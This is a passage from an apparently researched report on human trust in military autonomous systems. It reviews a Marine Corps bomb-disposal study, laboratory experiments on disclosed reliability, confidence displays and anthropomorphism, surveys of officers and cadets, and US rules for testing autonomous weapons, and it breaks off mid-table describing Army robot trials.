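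Anderson and Mun recognised that the rows did not match, and tried to fix this by drawing new samples from the data and repeating the regression about a thousand times. The average R² was 0.615, almost exactly what random numbers would give. Each predictor had a p-value below 0.05 in about 5 percent of the runs and below 0.10 in about 10 percent, which is also what chance would produce. Resampling cannot recover a link between a person's first and later opinions if nobody recorded which answers belonged to the same person.

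The researchers conclude that no amount of written information lets a survey predict field test results. The regression supports neither this conclusion nor its opposite. A proper test would require giving each technician a code number, questioning them before and after they used the machines, and fitting far fewer predictors. This would add little to the cost of the next field trial and would show whether technicians who were wary at first stayed wary.

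The technical report's discussion of validity does not address any of these problems. It warns that an online test may not capture how insider-threat analysts do their jobs, but the participants in this experiment were bomb-disposal technicians who filled in paper forms. The passage presumably came from another study.

### Two conclusions from the same data

In the January 2021 journal article, Anderson and Mun conclude that additional information on paper, without hands-on testing, brings "only minor benefits". The results are consistent with small benefits or with none. But the experiment tested whether rearranging a datasheet helps, and the HAL group received no additional information. A page of test results listing the number of failures and their causes might have helped more.

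The doctoral dissertation that came out of Anderson and Mun's work two months later has a stronger conclusion. According to its abstract, people in high-risk situations cannot develop trust in a technology without operational information about it, and the level of automation does not affect whether they develop that trust.

The dissertation probably contains no new participants. Its abstract describes one experiment with three systems, and the May 2021 slides of the same title list groups of the same sizes as in the 2019 data. In the slides, the group of 19 received "operational info". If these are the 19 people from the field phase, they did more than read about the systems. Fifteen of them had trained on the machines and operated them over 12 days, and the other four had watched.

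How encouraging the conclusion is for a trust score depends on what "operational information" means. Taken literally, it is information that a score could present to people who have never used a machine. If it means the field trial, the finding is only that people who had used the machines accepted them more on average, which does not support replacing use with anything else.

The data also do not show that trust was impossible without operational information. Of the 43 people in the classroom groups, 36 had an average trust score above the neutral 3 for the autonomous machine, so most had some trust in it, though it was lukewarm. In the field group, 13 of the 19 scored above 3. In the slides, Anderson and Mun also state that operational information raised acceptance "in all cases". Averaged over the three machines, acceptance was higher in the field group (4.08) than in the datasheet group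 (3.54) or the HAL group (3.60), but it was not higher for the autonomous machine.

The claim that the level of automation did not matter has a similar weakness. People rated the three machines much alike in the classroom, but in the field the average ratings ranged from 4.72 for the directly controlled machine to 3.51 for the autonomous one. Averaging all the groups shrinks this gap, which may be why the level of automation appeared not to matter. A more careful reading is that technicians had little basis for telling the machines apart until they used them.

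There is no sign that anyone ran the planned experiment with hypothetical HAL scores, and the proposal that Anderson and Mun reissued in 2021 contains no results from it. Nobody has therefore tested whether a HAL score is accurate or how it affects technicians' willingness. The existing data also include no group that read an honest record of the machines' performance without using them, as readers of a trust score would.

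## Experiments on telling users how reliable a system is

Nobody in Anderson and Mun's Marine Corps experiment saw a score, but psychologists have often given people a figure for a machine's reliability, or a description of the machine, and then watched them use it. These experiments can show whether such information changes people's trust before they use the machine, whether it brings their reliance closer to the machine's real performance, and whether its effect lasts once they have their own experience. Few measured all three.

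### Disclosing the reliability of a combat identification aid

The most relevant of the older experiments, published by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands in 2009, simulated a rifle-mounted aid for preventing friendly fire. Bryant (2009) summarises it in *Combat Identification (15au)* for Canada's defence research agency. The aid sends a laser query, and transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets reply. A reply identifies a friend, but enemies, civilians and friends with broken transponders all fail to reply. A soldier can use the lack of a reply properly only if she knows how often targets that don't reply are hostile.

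In the experiment, 24 people decided whether to shoot at simulated targets, with and without the aid. Wang and his co-authors varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants what it was. They measured reliance with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people distinguish enemies from friends (their sensitivity) from how readily they shoot when in doubt (their response bias). Knowing how reliable the aid is should change the bias. A soldier should shoot if what she sees is more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend by at least this ratio:

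threshold = (chance of a friend ÷ chance of an enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

Suppose 80 percent of the targets that do not reply are enemies, and shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy. The threshold is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, so the soldier should shoot even at a target that looks somewhat more like a friend. If half are enemies, the threshold rises to 1. It is also 1 if 80 percent are enemies but shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy. The researchers could compare each participant's bias with the best possible one to see who relied on the aid too much or too little. A soldier can use a figure like 80 percent directly in this calculation, but cannot do the same with a HAL total.

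Participants who knew the aid's true reliability trusted and relied on it more appropriately. The others had difficulty estimating its reliability, even though they were using it. This is good evidence that an accurate number can give users information that a short period of experience does not. The benefit lasted while people used the aid, but this was an easy test because a true number agrees with direct experience. Bryant does not mention measuring trust before first use, so the experiment provides little evidence about initial trust.

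Participants who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not highly correlated. Bryant suggests that belief affects reliance through trust. This may be right, but a sample of 24 is too small to show it. If belief correlated with trust at 0.5, and trust with reliance at 0.5, an effect running entirely through trust would produce a correlation of only 0.25 between belief and reliance, below the roughly 0.4 needed for statistical significance in a sample of this size.

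In a follow-up, changing how people activated the aid and what form its feedback took affected their trust in it but generally not their reliance on it. Another experiment compared ways of displaying the reliability figure. A graphic that faded as reliability fell improved sensitivity, and people relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined the reliability with the identification than when the two appeared separately. A reliability figure may therefore be more useful when shown on a weapon's sight than when given in a briefing a week earlier. According to Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot?*, Jamieson later found that target-detection software helped soldiers shoot better, especially when they knew how far to trust it.

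### A description without a number

For *Is ignorance bliss?*, Madhavan (2014) asked 40 American undergraduates to act as airport luggage screeners. Each student saw 400 X-ray images for four seconds each, and a fifth of them contained a knife. After each image, an automated aid gave its diagnosis, the student decided whether there was a knife, and the computer showed whether the student was right. The aid was correct on 70 percent of the images in one half of the task and 90 percent in the other.

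Half of the students knew only that they would have an automated aid. The others read about its development and functions, and that it was new and nobody had yet established its credibility. This description included no reliability figure, but it raised average trust from 5.59 to 6.90, a larger difference than that between the two versions of the aid (5.77 and 6.72). Madhavan measured trust only after each block of 200 images, so the effect on initial trust is unknown. But the effect evidently lasted through a good deal of experience, with feedback on every image.

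The description also changed how often students agreed with the aid. When the 70 percent aid found no knife, students who had read the description agreed with it 74 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. The difference was not significant for the 90 percent aid. Students who had read the description agreed with 62 percent of the aid's alarms, compared with 55 percent for the others. Madhavan calls this difference significant, but the p-value was 0.07 and the paper's threshold was 0.05.

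Madhavan concludes that the description led to more appropriate use. Whether it did depends on how often the aid's diagnoses were right, which a single accuracy figure does not reveal. If the aid was equally accurate on bags with and without knives, the figures are:

| Accuracy of the aid | Alarms that were right | All-clears that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37% | 90% |
| 90% | 69% | 97% |

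Most of the 70 percent aid's alarms were false, because knives were rare. The students were probably right to agree with more of its all-clears, but may have been wrong to agree with more of its alarms. Madhavan did not analyse how many knives they found, so it is unclear whether they became better screeners.

Even where the students' extra reliance was sensible, it was sensible by luck, because they had read nothing about how accurate the aid was. The same description might have raised their reliance on a much worse aid. The result doesn't conflict with the Marine Corps study, which only rearranged the facts.

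### When the number is wrong

Anderson and Mun left inaccurate scores out of their study, but Barg-Walkow and Rogers had tested them by 2015 in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*. Their participants did two tasks at once with the help of automation that was 75 percent reliable. Some were told the correct figure, while others were told 60 or 90 percent. One experiment lasted two days and the other lasted four.

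Before using the automation, people expected whatever reliability the researchers had stated. This is the clearest evidence that a number can shape initial expectations, whether or not it is true. After the first day of use, the estimates of people who had been told 90 percent no longer differed from the true figure. But those who had been told 60 percent kept underestimating the automation until the end, even in the four-day experiment.

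Participants used the system throughout, so lack of experience does not explain why they kept underestimating it. Perhaps they noticed the failures they expected and gave less weight to the successes. Whatever the cause, a score that is too low could do lasting damage to a good robot's reputation, even among technicians who try it.

The quick correction of the 90 percent claim is less reassuring for a bomb-disposal team, which would gather the same evidence much more slowly. Someone who expects a 10 percent failure rate should see about two failures in 20 uses. At the true rate of 25 percent, there would be about five. A machine that really was 90 percent reliable would fail five or more times in 20 uses only about 4 percent of the time, so 20 uses give fair warning that the claim is wrong. A laboratory participant can complete them in a few minutes, but a team that sends its robot out once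 a week would need almost five months, and each failure during that time could put somebody next to a bomb.

Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences in how much the groups used the automation. Use generally stayed the same or rose with experience, whatever people had been told about its reliability. People given the correct statement did not use the automation noticeably differently from those given false ones, so the experiment offers little support for the idea that a true score improves reliance.

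Mathematical models of trust offer one way to think about how long a first impression lasts. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, modelled the trust of 51 people who supervised simulated robots searching for survivors. In simplified form, their model is:

new trust = a × old trust + b × performance + c

The values of a, b and c can differ between good and bad performance, so trust can fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly. Suppose trust rises by 2 points after each success and falls by 20 after each failure. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten would then lose 2 points of trust over every ten missions, even though its performance had not changed.

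The value of *a* determines how fast the effect of an initial score fades. Suppose two technicians read different scores for the same robot, so that their trust differs by 40 points, and then watch the same missions. If *a* is 0.9, the gap shrinks to about 14 points after ten missions and 5 after 20. If *a* is 1, it stays at 40 points. Except near the ends of the trust scale, such a model predicts that undue optimism and undue pessimism fade at the same rate, but Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that they fade at different rates. Williams and colleagues were not studying the effect of a stated score, and their model would probably need another term to describe it.

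### Confidence in a particular task

A system's average record is only a rough guide to whether it will succeed at a particular task, such as driving a truck across a flooded road. Some systems therefore estimate their own chance of success for the task at hand. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen, 2017) gives the example of an unmanned ground vehicle trying to leave a road network while a pursuer hunts it. The operator doesn't know in detail how the vehicle makes decisions, but the vehicle can display the probability that its plan will succeed. The operator can then approve or reject the plan, or make the vehicle more cautious.

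People still have to interpret such an estimate. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* describes a 2025 experiment in which Scielzo and Lin put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator. Each participant directed four drones against enemy air defences. A tablet displayed a confidence score from 0 to 100 percent for every possible target, and participants were to treat any score above 80 as a recommendation to attack. They could also check each drone's sensor data, and after acting they learned whether the target was real or a decoy.

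Each participant flew four missions, each with five possible targets. In one mission all the scores were accurate, and in another all were misleading. A third began with three accurate scores and ended with two misleading ones, and a fourth began with three misleading scores and ended with two accurate ones. Trust averaged 3.82 on a five-point scale in the two missions that began with accurate scores, and 2.37 in the two that began with misleading ones. In the latter two, participants noticed that something was wrong and followed fewer recommendations, but they still identified fewer targets correctly.

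Scielzo and Lin's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that accuracy at the start of a mission anchors trust and that later changes matter little. The mission that began well had three accurate scores and the one that began badly had two, so the order was not the only difference. The design table and the text also give different patterns for two of the missions, although the patterns in the text fit the results better. All participants saw confidence scores, so the experiment can't show whether pilots would have done better or worse without them.

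People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. In the experiment reported in *Learning to Trust* (2026), some participants worked with an AI that overstated its confidence, some with one that understated it, and others with one whose confidence was reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Participants improved steadily in every condition, including the reversed one. The paper's explanation is that people adjust both their baseline trust in the AI and how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. A user of an overconfident AI might lower their baseline trust, while a user of the reversed one would have to learn to treat high confidence as a bad sign.

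This is encouraging for systems that people use often, but it is a problem for the trust-score proposal. Participants learned to interpret the score by seeing how its predictions turned out, and the newcomers for whom Anderson and Mun designed their score have not had that practice. An operator who has seen a robot fail after reporting 90 percent confidence can adjust for its overestimates, but someone reading the figure for the first time can only accept it as stated or ignore it.

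Displaying an AI's confidence may do little by itself. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes two earlier experiments. In one, the AI's confidence barely affected trust, while its stated and actual accuracy mattered more. In the other, displaying confidence helped people calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with the AI. Participants in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), who answered questions with AI help, also paid little attention to confidence when deciding whether to switch to the AI's answer. The quality of the AI's explanation affected that decision considerably.

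Explanations do not always help either. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. They answered 49.8 percent of the questions correctly after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after seeing its explanation, though they felt more confident. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as before, they could have done much better by copying its answers.

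The more confident people had been in their own answer, the less likely they were to accept a conflicting one from the AI. Each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of acceptance by about 42 percent. Someone with a 50 percent chance of accepting the AI's answer would have about a 37 percent chance if she were one point more confident, and 25 percent if she were two points more confident. Experienced technicians who are sure of their own judgement might give a robot's estimate just as little weight, which would protect them from bad estimates but also lead them to disregard good ones.

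Exaggerating an AI's confidence can improve people's decisions when they would otherwise ignore good advice. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites a 2022 study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. But exaggeration helps only where people rely on the machine too little, and it makes them more likely to follow bad advice as well as good. If an acquisition office inflated its trust scores, technicians who found out would also have a reason to doubt every later score.

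### A name, a voice or a face

Trust can rise without any information about performance. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley assigned 100 people to one of three simulated cars: an ordinary car, a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a car with the same abilities plus a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. The voice followed nearly the same script that an experimenter read aloud to drivers of the unnamed self-driving car.

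People who drove Iris rated their car as smarter and better at sensing its surroundings, anticipating events and planning a route, although the two self-driving cars were equally good at all of these. The voice had given people false beliefs about the kind of ability that a trust score ought to measure.

Waytz and colleagues also found more overall trust in Iris, a moderate difference of about half a standard deviation. Their measure combined questionnaire answers with heart rate and how startled people looked when another car hit theirs. The questionnaire answers alone did not differ significantly between the two self-driving cars, so most of the evidence comes from the drivers' calmness in the collision. That calmness may reflect trust, but a pleasant voice might also relax people who still wouldn't trust the car to drive.

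Iris's drivers also blamed the car less for the collision. This was reasonable, since the other driver had caused it and almost nobody could have avoided it. The experiment did not test whether people would also excuse a humanlike machine for its own mistakes, since the car never made any. That question is more important for armed forces, because operators who make excuses for a robot may not report its failures.

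*Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, Fink and colleagues, 2012) compared two versions of a simulated phone app that differed only in the picture they displayed, either a set of gears or a smiling doctor. Forty-five students and 45 adults aged 64 to 83, none of them diabetic, answered 30 questions about managing diabetes. A third of the participants had no help, and the rest used one of the two versions. The app was wrong on ten questions, but never on the first seven, which gave people time to build up trust.

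The doctor's picture raised trust mainly among the students, but it affected how much both age groups relied on the app. Pak and colleagues suggest using such features where people underuse a reasonably reliable aid. Someone who always agreed with the app would have got 20 questions right. That would help a person who could answer only 15 alone but harm one who could answer 25, and neither could tell from the picture whether agreeing with the app would help them. An R&D World article about the study also mentions the dangers of trusting unreliable aids.

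These effects may be small in general. Pak and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis of 25 studies in which adding a face to an interface accounted for about 2.6 percent of the variation in people's opinions and 0.8 percent in their performance. (They print the second figure as 0.008 percent, but their correlation of 0.09 implies 0.8 percent.) The HAL headings use the human body only to organise a briefing, so these findings don't count directly against them. They are a reason not to judge any trust score by how much it raises trust, since a photograph of a doctor might also raise it.

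### From students at screens to a bomb-disposal team

The participants in these experiments had little to lose, and nobody was harmed if they missed a knife. Madhavan's students took part for course credit, and Pak and colleagues paid their older participants seven dollars an hour. Higher stakes could make technicians read a score more carefully, or refuse to act on any number they had not checked themselves. The laboratory results do not show which is more likely. The F-16 study used trained pilots, which makes it more relevant, but they were in no danger either.

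Most of the machines in these experiments also only gave advice. Konaev and colleagues note that much of the research on trust between people and machines concerns automation or older expert systems, and notably less concerns autonomous systems. A screener who doubts an aid can look at the bag again, but a technician who has sent a robot around a corner may have no second source of information and no chance to overrule the robot before it touches something.

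Participants in the laboratory also had the aid in front of them for the whole session and decided only how often to follow it, whereas technicians can leave a robot in the truck. So although false statements barely changed how much participants used the aid, a low score might still stop a team from trying the robot at all, which is the decision Anderson and Mun wanted to influence.

Some of the results probably apply to technicians too. If people struggle to judge a machine's reliability in an experiment with many trials, technicians who see it work a few times a month should find it even harder, and an accurate reliability figure would help them more. There is also no obvious reason why training in explosives would protect them from being swayed by a confident description or a friendly voice.

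Barg-Walkow and Rogers knew that their automation was 75 percent reliable because they had set its failure rate, but an armed force has to estimate a new robot's reliability from tests. If the robot succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 51 to 91 percent. That range covers nearly the whole span between the falsely low and falsely high statements in the experiment. The participants heard a single figure, so it is hard to say how a technician would respond to a range this wide.

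## Surveys of service members and officers

Surveys cover groups that laboratory studies mostly miss, such as military cadets and the senior officers who will decide how to use autonomous systems. Most surveys record only what people say they would do with a machine they have never seen. The most useful ones are also experiments, where researchers vary the description of a machine and measure how much the answers change.

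When researchers ask what matters, people name things that a trust score could help with. *Transparency about autonomous military systems is critical to acceptance, research says*, a University of Alabama in Huntsville press release about a project with funding from the Naval Postgraduate School, quotes the researcher Lisa Matsuyama, who calls understanding a system's capabilities "imperative" to its adoption. In a journal article based on 47 interviews, Weger, Matsuyama and others on the same team instead identify reliability and ease of use as important regardless of the level of automation. Ease of use is also part of the technology acceptance model.

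The two accounts are compatible, since a user needs to know both what a machine can do and how often it works. But interviews do not show how much a given piece of information would change anyone's mind, because an operator may sincerely call reliability essential and still pay little attention to a reliability figure.

### The effect of a testing record

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser was described in some cases as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task and in others as "still undergoing testing". Neither description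 gave an accuracy figure.

Participants changed their answers after 23 percent of recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, extensive testing raised that rate by 1.7 percentage points. About half the recommendations must have matched the participant's first answer and given no reason to change it, so the effect among the rest may have been about 3.4 points, which is still small.

The description also had most of its effect on participants who already trusted AI, and made little difference to those whose general trust in AI was below the median. Anderson and Mun want a trust score to win over reluctant users, but these results suggest that those users may be the least likely to respond to it.

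Military cadets responded more strongly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university:

| Rate of changing an answer | Extensively tested adviser | Adviser still in testing |
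|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Comparable civilians | 11.7% | 11.4% |

These rates combine AI and human advisers. The cadets' rate nearly doubled when the adviser had a good testing record, but it hardly differed between AI and human advisers. The ratio is safer to use than the difference in percentage points, because the paper's summary statistics give overall rates about twice as high as these.

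Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Skill at the task may also explain it. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. In the original survey, the participants who did best in practice also distinguished between the two AI descriptions, changing their answers about 20 percent of the time for the tested AI and 16 percent for the other. Those who did badly in practice treated both alike. People who can do a job themselves may be more selective about whose advice they take. The two groups also answered three years apart, and many people started using AI chatbots during that time.

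Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated, partly because they responded to evidence of testing. But the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, and cadets who followed it more often gained nothing. Relying more on a tested system would usually be sensible outside the experiment, where thorough testing tends to produce better machines. The result shows that a testing record can affect reliance even when it carries no information about accuracy.

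How the cadets handled wrong advice is better evidence of good judgement. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features themselves, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that the cadets were no more willing than civilians to accept good advice. This figure probably counts some cases of agreement with the AI as rejection. The researchers write that they analysed only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But there were 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would give about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The analysis includes 516. For the civilians, the same calculation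 gives 1,560, and the analysis includes 1,592. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected good advice.

### Accuracy, human control and the mission

A commander considering a real system would weigh its accuracy against many other factors. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) measured these trade-offs with a *conjoint experiment*, in which people rate imaginary cases whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature separately. The participants were serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate future generals and admirals. These officers have long experience but are more likely to manage such systems than operate them.

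In October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lushenko gives the sample as nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings, and notes that it does not represent the US military as a whole. The main effects, converted to points on the five-point scale, were:

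| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −1.2 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of partial human control | −0.4 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.3 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.2 |

Precision, meaning how rarely the system misidentifies targets, affected serving officers' trust about as much as human control or regulation did, and somewhat more than the type of mission. This is the best evidence that information about accuracy can change their trust. The effect was also much larger than the effect of Horowitz and Kahn's vague description of testing on the public, although the two experiments measured different things.

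The ranking depends partly on the ranges that Lushenko chose. One officer mentioned systems that kill one or two thousand civilians, and going from almost no deaths to that many is a far bigger change than going from moderate to maximum precision. The descriptions also presented casualties as known outcomes, but a score for a new machine could only predict them.

Even so, the results raise doubts about a score made up only of a machine's attributes. The officers cared most about whom the technology killed, which a HAL total doesn't include. They also judged accuracy in light of the mission. One wanted "above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable, so a score would be useful to that officer only if it gave the accuracy for that kind of strike. Another would never fully trust AI "no matter how good it is", so a score might make no difference.

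In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the US Reserve Officers' Training Corps. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, particularly if they contributed a lot to the mission. These cadets might adopt a robot with a mediocre score that their future commanders would refuse.

Human control had a much larger effect in Australia. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed more than 800 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2019. They asked how willing the cadets would be to deploy in a team with robots at four levels of independence:

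- An operator controls every function. Only 3.3 percent of cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.
- The robot performs some preprogrammed functions under human control. Six percent were unwilling to some degree.
- The robot makes preprogrammed decisions about using force in predefined areas. Only 51.7 percent were still willing or somewhat willing, and many more were unsure.
- The robot can use force independently. Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would not deploy with it, but their figures for the three services (48.2 percent of Army cadets, 50 percent of Air Force and 41.9 percent of Navy) average about 47 percent.

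Willingness fell from more than 90 percent at the first level of independence to about half at the third. Accuracy had no effect that large on any group, but the Australian questions did not tell the cadets how well the robots worked. The cadets may have treated independence as a sign of danger because they had no other information to judge by. They also judged all four levels in one survey, which probably encouraged them to give a different answer for each.

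Opinions about autonomous weapons can change when people learn what the weapons would achieve. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2016 study in which Horowitz found that 48 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Opposition fell to 27 percent if the weapons protected US troops and were more effective than remotely operated ones. It is unclear how much of the drop came from effectiveness and how much from protecting troops.

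The Australian cadets' priorities were similar. Between 83 and 89 percent said reducing harm to their own forces, allies and civilians was an important benefit of autonomous systems, while only 26.5 percent said so about lower costs. They would probably be more interested in a record of how often a robot had endangered the people around it than in points for its speed or processor.

### Familiarity with AI

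The effect of familiarity on trust varies. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) used surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of autonomous vehicles, surgery and cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. People who used ride-sharing apps, and so already let someone else drive them, were also more positive about autonomous vehicles. But people were less keen on technology that would take over tasks they were used to doing themselves. If soldiers feel the same way, experienced convoy drivers may be less willing than passengers to accept autonomous vehicles.

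In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment, people with intermediate familiarity with AI relied on it most. They had an estimated 29 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI, compared with 19 percent for the least familiar participants and 22 percent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that further knowledge makes them aware of its limits. This is plausible, but the experiment compared different people at one time and did not track whether anyone's reliance changed as they learned.

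The West Point cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more likely to find it exciting, but they were also more worried about its dangers. Civilians who agreed that AI is more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 points. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate experiment with war-college officers, in which the more educated officers trusted such technologies less.

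None of these measures of familiarity captures anything close to experience with a particular machine. For their familiarity scale, Horowitz and Kahn asked whether people had heard about AI from friends, family or the news, which is closer to measuring whether they know its reputation. Using a chatbot or writing software might teach a soldier that AI makes mistakes, but it would not teach them where a particular autonomous truck gets stuck.

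Horowitz and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 39 percent of respondents preferred to wait to hear about other people's experiences before trying something new. This gives some support to passing on earlier users' experience, but it doesn't show that a trust score would satisfy these respondents as well as a conversation.

### Stated willingness and use under fire

Everyone in these surveys answered in safety. Lushenko acknowledges that his questionnaire does not reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep. Researchers could adjust for this if stress always changed people's behaviour in the same direction.

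The available evidence is mixed on whether pressure makes people rely more on machines. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were 3.5 points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft and could leave less time to look. That was about twice the effect of the testing record, and it suggests that pressure may increase reliance. But Lushenko describes a 2017 survey by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald in which troops responsible for coordinating drones with ground forces preferred crewed aircraft to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings, and the survey measured only stated preferences, but its respondents knew the work far better than most people in the other surveys.

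A refusal on a questionnaire may not predict a refusal in practice. Twenty-seven of the Australian cadets were reluctant to deploy even with a robot under full human control. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that cadets would refuse to serve in a unit with remotely operated gun turrets or Reaper drones, although both fit descriptions in the survey that made some cadets hesitate.

Approval can be just as misleading about trust. In Lushenko's 2023 experiment, officers read about AI systems that varied in purpose and in whether people or machines supervised them. The officers supported battlefield AI under machine supervision about 6.5 percent more than AI in general, but they trusted it significantly less than they supported it. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept technologies that the services' plans for future wars depend on. An acquisition office that treated their approval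 as trust might buy a system that its users watch too closely for it to be useful.

Most of these surveys also measure willingness only once, before the machine has had a chance to fail. Lushenko cites research in which people's high initial trust in AI declined as it made errors, so a cadet willing to deploy with a robot today may be less willing after it fails on a mission.

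## Measuring trust in military tests and exercises

Soldiers can judge a machine better when they have just used it than when they have only read about it. US forces can regularly collect such judgements, because their rules require realistic trials of new autonomous weapons and units try out prototypes in exercises. Testers could use the same trials and exercises to log the successes and failures needed for a trust score.

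### What US rules require before fielding

The main rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The services must give every such weapon realistic operational testing that allows for an enemy who adapts. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Before approving fielding, they check that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and operators' training covers its limits.

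Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden missile attacks, but they still need testing. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so testing is still formally required, but the senior officials no longer have to confirm that the tests were good enough.

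The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, such as the driverless trucks in a supply convoy. DoD's 2024 manual on operational testing does cover them if they are autonomous or contain AI. It requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers must also evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". On its own, that item is a poor test of calibrated trust, because a crew that trusted the system far too much would pass it. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature.

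Neither document allows a trust score to replace an operational test. The manual tells testers to make the most of earlier data, including the contractor's own tests and simulations, so a score with a good record could help them plan a trial. The manual also requires a model card, a short document on an AI model's capabilities, limits and measured performance. A model card is more useful than a single total score, but it doesn't describe the whole machine. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system and its modules may not correlate directly with how the system performs in operations. This warning also applies to HAL, which would score a robot's parts.

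These rules may be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, and the deadline is 3 September, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which are all properties of the machine, and sets no goal for operators' trust.

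The Pentagon has also disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, as DefenseScoop notes. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much weight officials give to soldiers' opinions of a weapon during its trials.

### The Army's trials with armed robots

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, lists calibrated trust among the areas that testers need to examine to avoid costly rework. But testers first need a way to measure it. In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), and a laboratory at the Army's Armaments Center took on the work concerning armed robots.

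Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how the laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events:

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks without robots, then with those expected by 2030 and by 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched live drops, handled the drones and heard why some had failed |
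| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones, and 6 worked with an armed four-legged robot |

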